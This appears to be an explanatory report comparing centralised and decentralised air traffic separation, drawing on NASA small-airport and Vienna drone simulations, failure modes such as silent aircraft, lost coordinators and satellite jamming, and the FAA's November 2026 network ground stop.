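At NASA, Xue simulated 3,800 scenarios in which 3 to 70 small aircraft crossed an area 1.5 nautical miles wide, with a required separation of only 50 feet. The central method solved the most urgent conflict first and checked each solution against the others. In the decentralised method, each aircraft followed the same rules on its own. At least two aircraft came too close in 3.2% of scenarios under central control and 3.4% under decentralised control, a difference of about eight scenarios. The central method's advantage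 appeared mostly above 40 or 50 aircraft, when several conflicts happened at once. At 70 aircraft, it was 1.4% better on extra flight distance.

The central system's small lead disappeared when the simulated radio links lost even a few of its instructions. In a decentralised system, when half of the aircraft followed one set of rules and half followed another, the result was about as bad as if all had used the worse set. Xue's central method was simple, and a true optimiser might have gained more from seeing all the aircraft at once.

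### Thousands of drones over Vienna

*Metropolis II* (Veytia, Badea and colleagues) compared three ways of keeping delivery drones apart over Vienna, in simulations with about 1,700 to 8,300 aircraft per scenario. In the centralised version, one authority planned every flight before take-off so that no two would meet, and delayed departures where necessary. In the decentralised version, the drones resolved conflicts in flight by changing speed or altitude. In the hybrid version, flights were planned centrally and the drones resolved any conflicts the plan had missed.

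Conflicts, meaning predicted losses of separation, were far more common in the decentralised version than in the other two, and about ten times as common at high densities. The drones resolved most of them, and actual losses of separation were about as common as under central planning. Average delay was similarly low, but in the decentralised version it rose slightly with density and flights became less efficient. Without central planning, many drones took the shortest route, which crowded certain streets and junctions. Delay was shared most evenly among flights in the decentralised version.

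The hybrid version was the safest and by far the slowest. Its planner sent drones around the city centre on a ring of routes, which lengthened flights, and its delays grew quickly with density. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that led the hybrid design, credits it with the highest safety and capacity in its summary *A unified approach to airspace design and separation management for U-space*, but Veytia and colleagues write that it gained some of its safety by giving up capacity. They also recommend a hybrid, but with less strict planning before take-off.

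The comparison does not isolate the effect of centralisation, because the versions also used different airspace layouts. The decentralised version was not fully decentralised, since a central monitor raised the routing penalty for crowded streets, and drones could choose to reroute in response.

### Near the runway

All of these comparisons concern sectors, crossing traffic or drones in a city. There is much less evidence on airliners queuing for one runway, the situation the 2011 proposal addresses. Ding's small-airport simulations come closest. In them, the on-board scheduler caused somewhat more delay than the ground scheduler when traffic changed during a run. The NASA and Mumbai simulations include no comparison with ordinary radar control.

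Each of these tests also covered a single airport and did not follow the aircraft on to their next flights, so none could show delays spreading.

Agents in a holding stack could also do only so much to stop delays from spreading. An aircraft joining the stack at Mumbai has already left its departure airport and crossed the sectors on the way. The agents can choose which aircraft lands next, and so which onward flights leave late. Nikumbh and colleagues also want them to impose ground delays, but those would apply to flights that have not yet taken off, perhaps hundreds of miles away. To choose the right flights, the agents would need a forecast of the whole queue and a way to stop two airports from each delaying the same flight. Flow managers do this today, and the poor coordination at Newark shows that two central programs can also get it wrong.

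## What happens when parts fail

Decentralised control is also said to tolerate faults. The table compares how the 2011 holding stack, NASA's small-airport design and ordinary radar control at a large airport would respond to six kinds of failure. The entries for the stack are inferences from its design, because the only failure the 2011 paper provides for is an absent controller.

| What fails | Holding stack of 2011 | NASA's small-airport design | Radar control |
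|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft's position reports | No rule for its place in the queue | New entries stop until it has landed | Radar may still show it, and the controller keeps others clear |
| The truth of one aircraft's position reports | No independent check | No procedure | The controller can compare them with radar |
| The coordinator | No rule for replacing a failed leader | New entries stop, and pilots confirm the order by radio | Traffic falls, and controllers use larger gaps or neighbours take over |
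| The ground telecommunications network | Aircraft in the stack can still land, but new arrivals are a problem | The same | Departures stop, and controllers use whatever radios still work |
| Satellite navigation | Positions disappear, but altitudes remain | Positions and the approach path both disappear | Radar and ground-based landing aids still work |
| The software in every copy | All the aircraft make the same mistake | One wrong order reaches everyone, but pilots can see the traffic | One wrong plan reaches everyone, but controllers may catch it |

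### An aircraft falls silent

NASA's procedures are far more detailed. In 2005, Abbott and colleagues extended their small-airport concept to cover seven equipment failures, as well as emergencies and pilot errors. They included only failures they could reasonably expect to happen and changed the normal procedures as little as possible.

An aircraft's transmitter can fail without the crew noticing. The module therefore sends each aircraft a regular message confirming that it is receiving the aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts. If the confirmations stop, the crew knows that either its transmitter or its data link has a fault. What happens next depends on how far the aircraft has got:

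- If it has no place in the landing order yet, the module refuses it one, and it stays outside the area under a controller.
- If it has a place and its data link still works, it sends its position over the data link to the other aircraft in the area. The module admits nobody else until it has landed.
- If the data link has failed too, the module tells the other aircraft which one has gone silent. They switch to keeping apart by voice reports and land in the order they already have. Nobody may enter or take off until the silent aircraft has landed, and a controller has to tell the module when that happens.

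The others can continue because every aircraft stores the landing order for all the traffic around it. The 2011 design also gives each aircraft a copy of the queue, but NASA's copies all come from one source.

The last case causes long delays. Suppose four aircraft are in the area, the first is starting its approach and the silent one is last. Each pilot waits until the aircraft ahead reports the final approach fix, which leaves a gap of about 10 miles. At 94 knots, the silent aircraft lands about 29 minutes after the first starts its approach. If 12 arrivals an hour are heading for the airport, about six more reach the area in that time, and each must hold above it or go elsewhere. Keeping them out keeps the aircraft inside safe, but it moves the delay into the controller's airspace.

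Adding aircraft also adds parts that can fail. Suppose each aircraft's position output fails once in 1,000 hours of flight, and the module fails once in 1,000 hours of operation. With four aircraft always in the area, failed position outputs would stop new entries once every 250 hours on average, four times as often as module failures would.

An aircraft that can transmit but not receive is harder to spot, because it looks normal to other aircraft while its crew works from old information. The module checks for this by requiring the aircraft to send confirmations and status messages. If the aircraft can receive neither ADS-B nor the data link, the others again switch to voice reports and keep their order.

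Losing only the voice radio matters less. If the aircraft is already inside the area, the crew carries on as normal, because the landing order and traffic positions arrive by other means. If it is still outside, the module gives it a normal place in the order but admits no other aircraft until it has landed. Controllers treat it like any other aircraft without a radio.

The 2011 stack has no rules for an aircraft that falls silent. If the next aircraft to land does so, the others can wait for it, which blocks the queue, or pass it, which is dangerous if its crew can still hear and believes it is next. A controller has more information, because radar near a large airport usually still shows an aircraft whose transponder has failed, and a crew without a radio follows published rules about its route, height and timing.

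### An aircraft reports the wrong position

None of the seven equipment failures NASA considered involves an aircraft reporting a wrong position. The module checks that an aircraft's messages arrive, but a faulty receiver can produce messages that arrive regularly and contain false data.

A small position error at the wrong moment can remove most of the guaranteed spacing between aircraft. Suppose the leader on the approach reports a position two miles further along than it is. The pilot behind sees the required 6-mile gap and starts the approach when the real gap is 4 miles. If speeds range from 90 to 120 knots, the minimum gap guaranteed by Muñoz and colleagues' formula is then only a third of a mile instead of 3 miles. The concept also requires an onboard conflict warning, but if that works from the same broadcasts, it will have the same error.

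Radar would catch the error because it measures an aircraft's position independently. A controller who sees an aircraft's broadcast position two miles from its radar echo knows that something is wrong. But most of the small airports in NASA's programme lay outside radar coverage.

In the 2011 stack, a faulty leader could also send different aircraft conflicting information. Flight 3 leads a group whose only other member is Flight 4. Suppose a fault makes Flight 3 tell the other leaders that it will land third, while telling Flight 4 to land third. If Flight 4 then asks Flight 5, it hears two conflicting accounts and cannot tell which aircraft is at fault. A standard result in computing is that a group exchanging unsigned messages one to one needs at least four members to agree despite one such fault, and seven to agree despite two. Broadcasting reduces the problem because every aircraft in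 range hears the same message. The 2011 design loses some of that protection by sending messages through leaders. Digital signatures would restore part of it, since a leader could not alter a signed message without detection.

An aircraft can also report its position correctly while flying to the wrong place. NASA has a procedure for a pilot who breaks off a landing and heads for the wrong holding fix. To make this error, the pilot has to fly the wrong procedure and overlook the fix named on the display, the path on the map and an alert. A pilot who notices the error must not turn back towards the correct fix, because that could lead into other traffic. Instead, the pilot announces the problem, keeps climbing on the wrong path until above the area, and asks a controller for a clearance.

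That might leave little vertical room between aircraft. The concept requires aircraft to climb at least 300 feet per mile. At that rate, in NASA's standard layout, an aircraft that starts from about 440 feet and flies the 11 miles straight to the fix would arrive at about 3,800 feet. It would pass only about 800 feet above an aircraft holding at 3,000 feet, and another might be waiting to enter at 4,000 feet. Many aircraft climb faster than the minimum, but the procedure does not guarantee the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

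### Losing the coordinator

Each group in the stack has a leader. If the radio fails on Flight 3, one of the three leaders in the earlier six-aircraft example, Flight 4 loses its only source of news about the rest of the stack. Flight 4 may not realise this, because silence could also mean that there is no news. Flights 1 and 5, the other leaders, would notice the failure only if they expected a reply. The controller overhears the aircraft but has no stated duty to check that each leader is still communicating.

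The obvious remedy is for the leader to send a regular "still here" message, as NASA's module does. The group has to decide how many missing messages mean that the leader has failed. Suppose a leader transmits every two seconds and one message in ten is lost at random. If three misses in a row count as a failure, the others notice within about six seconds, but each link produces more than one false alarm an hour. Waiting for six misses cuts false alarms to about one every 600 hours per link, but the others then take about twelve seconds to notice a failure.

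A leader hands over to the next in line when it leaves to land, but it cannot do so if its radio has failed. In that case, Flight 4 would presumably take charge.

Two aircraft can both act as leader if one wrongly treats the other as failed. For example, Flight 3's radio might be working, but its wing might block the signal to Flight 4 during a long turn. Flight 4 then removes Flight 3 from the queue and declares itself leader, while Flights 1 and 5 still receive Flight 3's signal and follow it. Flight 4 may detect the error when it contacts the other leaders, but the design has no rule for which of the two should step down. If both are still leaders when Flights 1 and 2 have landed, each will treat itself as next and leave for the runway.

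Majority voting would prevent this, but the whole stack has to vote. In a group of two, a majority is two, so Flight 4 could never replace a leader that had really failed. In the whole stack, four of the six aircraft must agree, and Flight 4 would not win enough votes because the others can still hear Flight 3. A leader that loses contact with the majority would also have to step down after a fixed time, in case the others have already replaced it.

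NASA's module is a single coordinator, so its loss is simpler to handle. The module sends regular status messages to aircraft and controllers. If these stop, everybody assumes the module has failed, and by default the area takes no new arrivals or departures. The pilots already inside confirm the landing order on the shared radio frequency. After landing, each pilot closes the flight plan so that controllers can remove the aircraft from their list for the area. When the area is empty, the airport goes back to admitting one aircraft at a time.

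A pilot who stops receiving the module's messages announces this on the shared frequency. If other aircraft have lost them too, the pilots treat the module as failed. If not, the fault is in the first aircraft's receiver, and the aircraft continue in their original order.

The procedure does not cover an aircraft that breaks off its landing after the module has failed. The aircraft still has its reserved holding place, but nothing assigns it a new place in the landing order, so the pilots would have to agree on one by voice.

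Going back to one aircraft at a time keeps aircraft apart, but this old rule can sustain only a third of the traffic. At a demand of 24 operations an hour, half of them landings, the queues would grow by eight arriving and eight departing aircraft each hour without the module. If the module came back after an hour, the airport could handle about 28 operations an hour, only four more than the demand, so clearing the queues would take about four hours.

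Abbott and colleagues use the same approach for a routine event, a change in the direction of landing while aircraft are in the area. The module stops new entries, the aircraft inside land or leave, and the area reopens with the new landing direction.

### What NASA tested with pilots

NASA tested two of the 2005 procedures with pilots in simulators, and neither involves failed equipment. One lets a pilot cancel an approach request and continue by sight. The other lets an aircraft in an emergency land ahead of the rest. Nikumbh and colleagues give such emergencies as the main reason for making aircraft the agents.

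In an emergency, the pilot announces the problem on the shared frequency and selects "emergency landing" on the display. The module stops new entries, identifies the aircraft to everyone and gives the others a revised order. If the emergency aircraft is holding at 3,000 feet with another directly below, it stays at 3,000 until it has left the fix on its approach, and then descends. If the emergency aircraft gets too close to the one ahead, its pilot can ask that aircraft to break off its approach. The rest wait until the emergency aircraft has crossed the start of the runway.

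The pilots found both procedures acceptable and reported no more workload than in normal operations. Abbott and colleagues wrote that the procedures as a whole still needed validation experiments and a fault-tree analysis.

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft becomes a danger to others only if its position broadcast, data link and voice radio all fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But if all three use one electrical supply, which fails in one hour out of 100,000, losing them all is about 10,000 times as likely. NASA's procedure for an aircraft that has lost both ADS-B and the data link relies on voice radio, so an analysis would have to check whether the three share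 a supply.

Ordinary simulation cannot confirm such small probabilities or show that a learned policy is safe. To estimate such risks, researchers can divide an accident into stages and start each stage's simulations from cases that reached the previous stage. If the chance of getting through each of three stages is 1 in 1,000, about 100,000 runs per stage give a reasonable estimate of the one-in-a-billion risk. The estimate does not account for failures missing from the model.

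The European iFly project studied the safety of self-separation, in which aircraft keep themselves apart, in very dense en-route traffic. Its final report, iFly (2012), covers May 2007 to August 2011. Because the idea was so new, the project addressed only the first phase of Europe's method for validating such concepts, which defines their scope (Bordón and García, 2012). Later phases examine whether a concept is feasible and prepare it for use. The project also dealt with cruising flight, where an aircraft has room to turn away, and not with the queue for a runway.

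### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In November 2026, a network fault led the FAA to halt departures across the United States. In present-day control, a controller at an en-route centre speaks to a distant aircraft through a radio site near it, which is connected to the centre by telecommunications lines. Radar data reach the centre in a similar way. A fault in these lines can therefore cut off a controller from aircraft whose own equipment is working.

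The problem began while L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician tried and failed to install new equipment at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The contractor tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fibre line had a fault. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of messages on the backup copper line.

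The companies still dispute who is to blame. L3Harris found an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct messages through a network, and says the change from copper to fibre made it worse. HPE, which supplied the newly installed device, says the device worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Bedford described a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined at the same moment. On 1 December, ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) still described the bad installation as the preliminary root cause.

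Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The flood disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, and the instability spread to several TRACONs. Investigators traced the excess traffic to El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

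The trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15, according to WOND Radio's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and all landed safely. NPR's account of Bedford's testimony refers to a complete shutdown, but the FAA said in a statement that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still track and talk to aircraft. Ryan reported that at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m. The FAA decided case by case which international flights could continue to the United States.

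The present system kept aircraft separated during this fault but failed badly at getting people to their destinations. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The stop lasted just over four hours, but the authorities did not expect a full recovery until late Sunday, two days later. When the module fails, NASA's procedures for small airports would also maintain separation but disrupt flights, on a much smaller scale.

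Whether a decentralised system would have done better depends on which of its links run through the ground network. Aircraft broadcast ADS-B positions directly to one another, and their crews can talk by radio without a ground line. In NASA's design, the module would be at the airport and have its own receiver, so the four aircraft in the area could still have landed in order. The next aircraft would have needed a controller's clearance to enter. At a small airport, that clearance often comes from an en-route centre through the radio sites that the flood disrupted, so no more aircraft might have been able to enter.

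Aircraft in the 2011 stack could also have kept landing if the directory was on board or at the airport. But the design uses data from a program at the en-route centres, and new arrivals have to cross the centres' airspace to reach the stack. Tumer and Agogino's fix agents would have done worse, because controllers have to carry out their settings. Only aircraft that kept themselves apart for the whole flight could have continued departing as usual, and the work on that idea in iFly went no further than defining its scope.

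The network failure also shows that decentralisation doesn't necessarily contain faults. Routers generally have no central coordinator, and each one uses its own information and what its neighbours send it to decide where to send a message. Yet trouble at two sites disrupted controllers' work across the country. To prevent a repeat, the FAA turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and on about 60 similar ones. Limiting how far a fault at one site can spread in this way matters more here than how many devices make decisions.

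Two other failures in 2026 stayed local. In August, a telecommunications fault at the Minneapolis centre made the FAA briefly pause flights into and out of its airspace (Aero Corner, *An FAA Equipment Outage and Northeast Storms Grounded Over 1,000 US Flights*, 2026). In September, railway construction workers cut a backup fibre line, and Newark temporarily lost radar communications (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*, 2026). The FAA cancelled hundreds of flights at Newark. R. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that the November failure was different because it was in the communication system itself and "propagated around the country".

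### When pilots have only each other

Hansman also pointed out that pilots can still talk directly to nearby crews during an outage, and that equipment on board shows them other aircraft. Where control is unavailable or badly disrupted, pilots can follow a formal procedure called Traffic Information Broadcasts by Aircraft. It is a form of decentralised separation by voice, and Australia has used it when short of controllers.

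All crews in the airspace tune to one frequency. Each announces its call sign, altitude, position and route about ten minutes before entering, before crossing a reporting point or another route, and at least every 20 minutes on long stretches in between. Crews also announce changes of altitude, which they should avoid unless they have a good reason, such as a conflict or bad weather. The procedure works partly by restricting what each crew may do, so others can predict the aircraft's path.

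Radio announcements between crews suit light traffic. If an announcement takes 15 seconds and each aircraft makes one every 20 minutes, 40 aircraft keep the frequency busy half the time. The 3,500 aircraft in the air on 13 November averaged about 160 per en-route centre. With one frequency per centre, their announcements would have taken 40 minutes of airtime every 20 minutes. More frequencies would help, but crews might then not hear an aircraft about to cross their path.

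The procedure also does not set a landing order. Pilots could agree on one by radio, as they do at airports without towers, but only for a few aircraft at a time.

### Losing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is another part that all the aircraft share. In NASA's small-airport design, each aircraft relies on it to know its own position, to report that position to others and to follow its path to the runway. The sample approach chart, for Melfa in Virginia, does not allow aircraft to navigate by distance-measuring ground beacons instead.

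The 2005 procedures deal with aircraft that lose their position reports one at a time, using voice as the fallback. If jamming deprives every aircraft of reliable position data at once, the pilots can still talk but have no reliable positions to report. The module would stop new entries as the broadcasts disappeared, but aircraft already inside would be in cloud with no working approach, near an airport that probably has no radar coverage.

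Aircraft holding at different levels in the 2011 stack would still be 1,000 feet apart, because they measure altitude by air pressure rather than by satellite. They would be in danger once they left for the runway, because they would then need horizontal positions to stay apart and the directory would no longer have any.

Radar control at a large airport has sources of position data that do not depend on satellites. Controllers can steer aircraft by heading, and many runways have an instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide aircraft down the last few miles. A decentralised system could also have several independent ways to measure position, but each aircraft would need to carry the equipment, or receive radar data from the ground and so depend on the ground again.

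### The same fault in every copy

A backup does not protect against a fault it shares with the main system. On 28 August 2023, Britain's flight-plan processing system received a plan that included two different points with the same name. The software could not handle the plan and shut down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too.

The copies of the queue in the 2011 stack could fail in the same way. If the program identified aircraft by flight number alone, and two airlines each had a Flight 212 in the stack, every copy would treat the two flights as one aircraft and give them one slot. Majority voting would not catch the error, because every copy would contain it.

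In NASA's design, one program issues the landing order, so a fault in it also affects every aircraft. But if the program gave two aircraft the same place, the second pilot would probably see the first aircraft there on the traffic display. Under radar control, too, a program drafts the order and a person checks it against the traffic.

Years of trouble-free use are limited evidence that a system can withstand rare combinations of events. Before the November flood, the FAA's contractor had installed 68 similar devices without a problem. Even if the devices had been identical and the sites alike, 68 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%, or one installation in 23.

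Manufacturers could each write different software for their aircraft, so that one mistake would not affect everyone. But aircraft that each calculate the landing order need the same answer, and different programs might give different ones. A separate checking program would avoid this conflict because it would not have to find a good order. For ten aircraft, it would only check that all 45 pairs have a safe gap, and reject the order otherwise.
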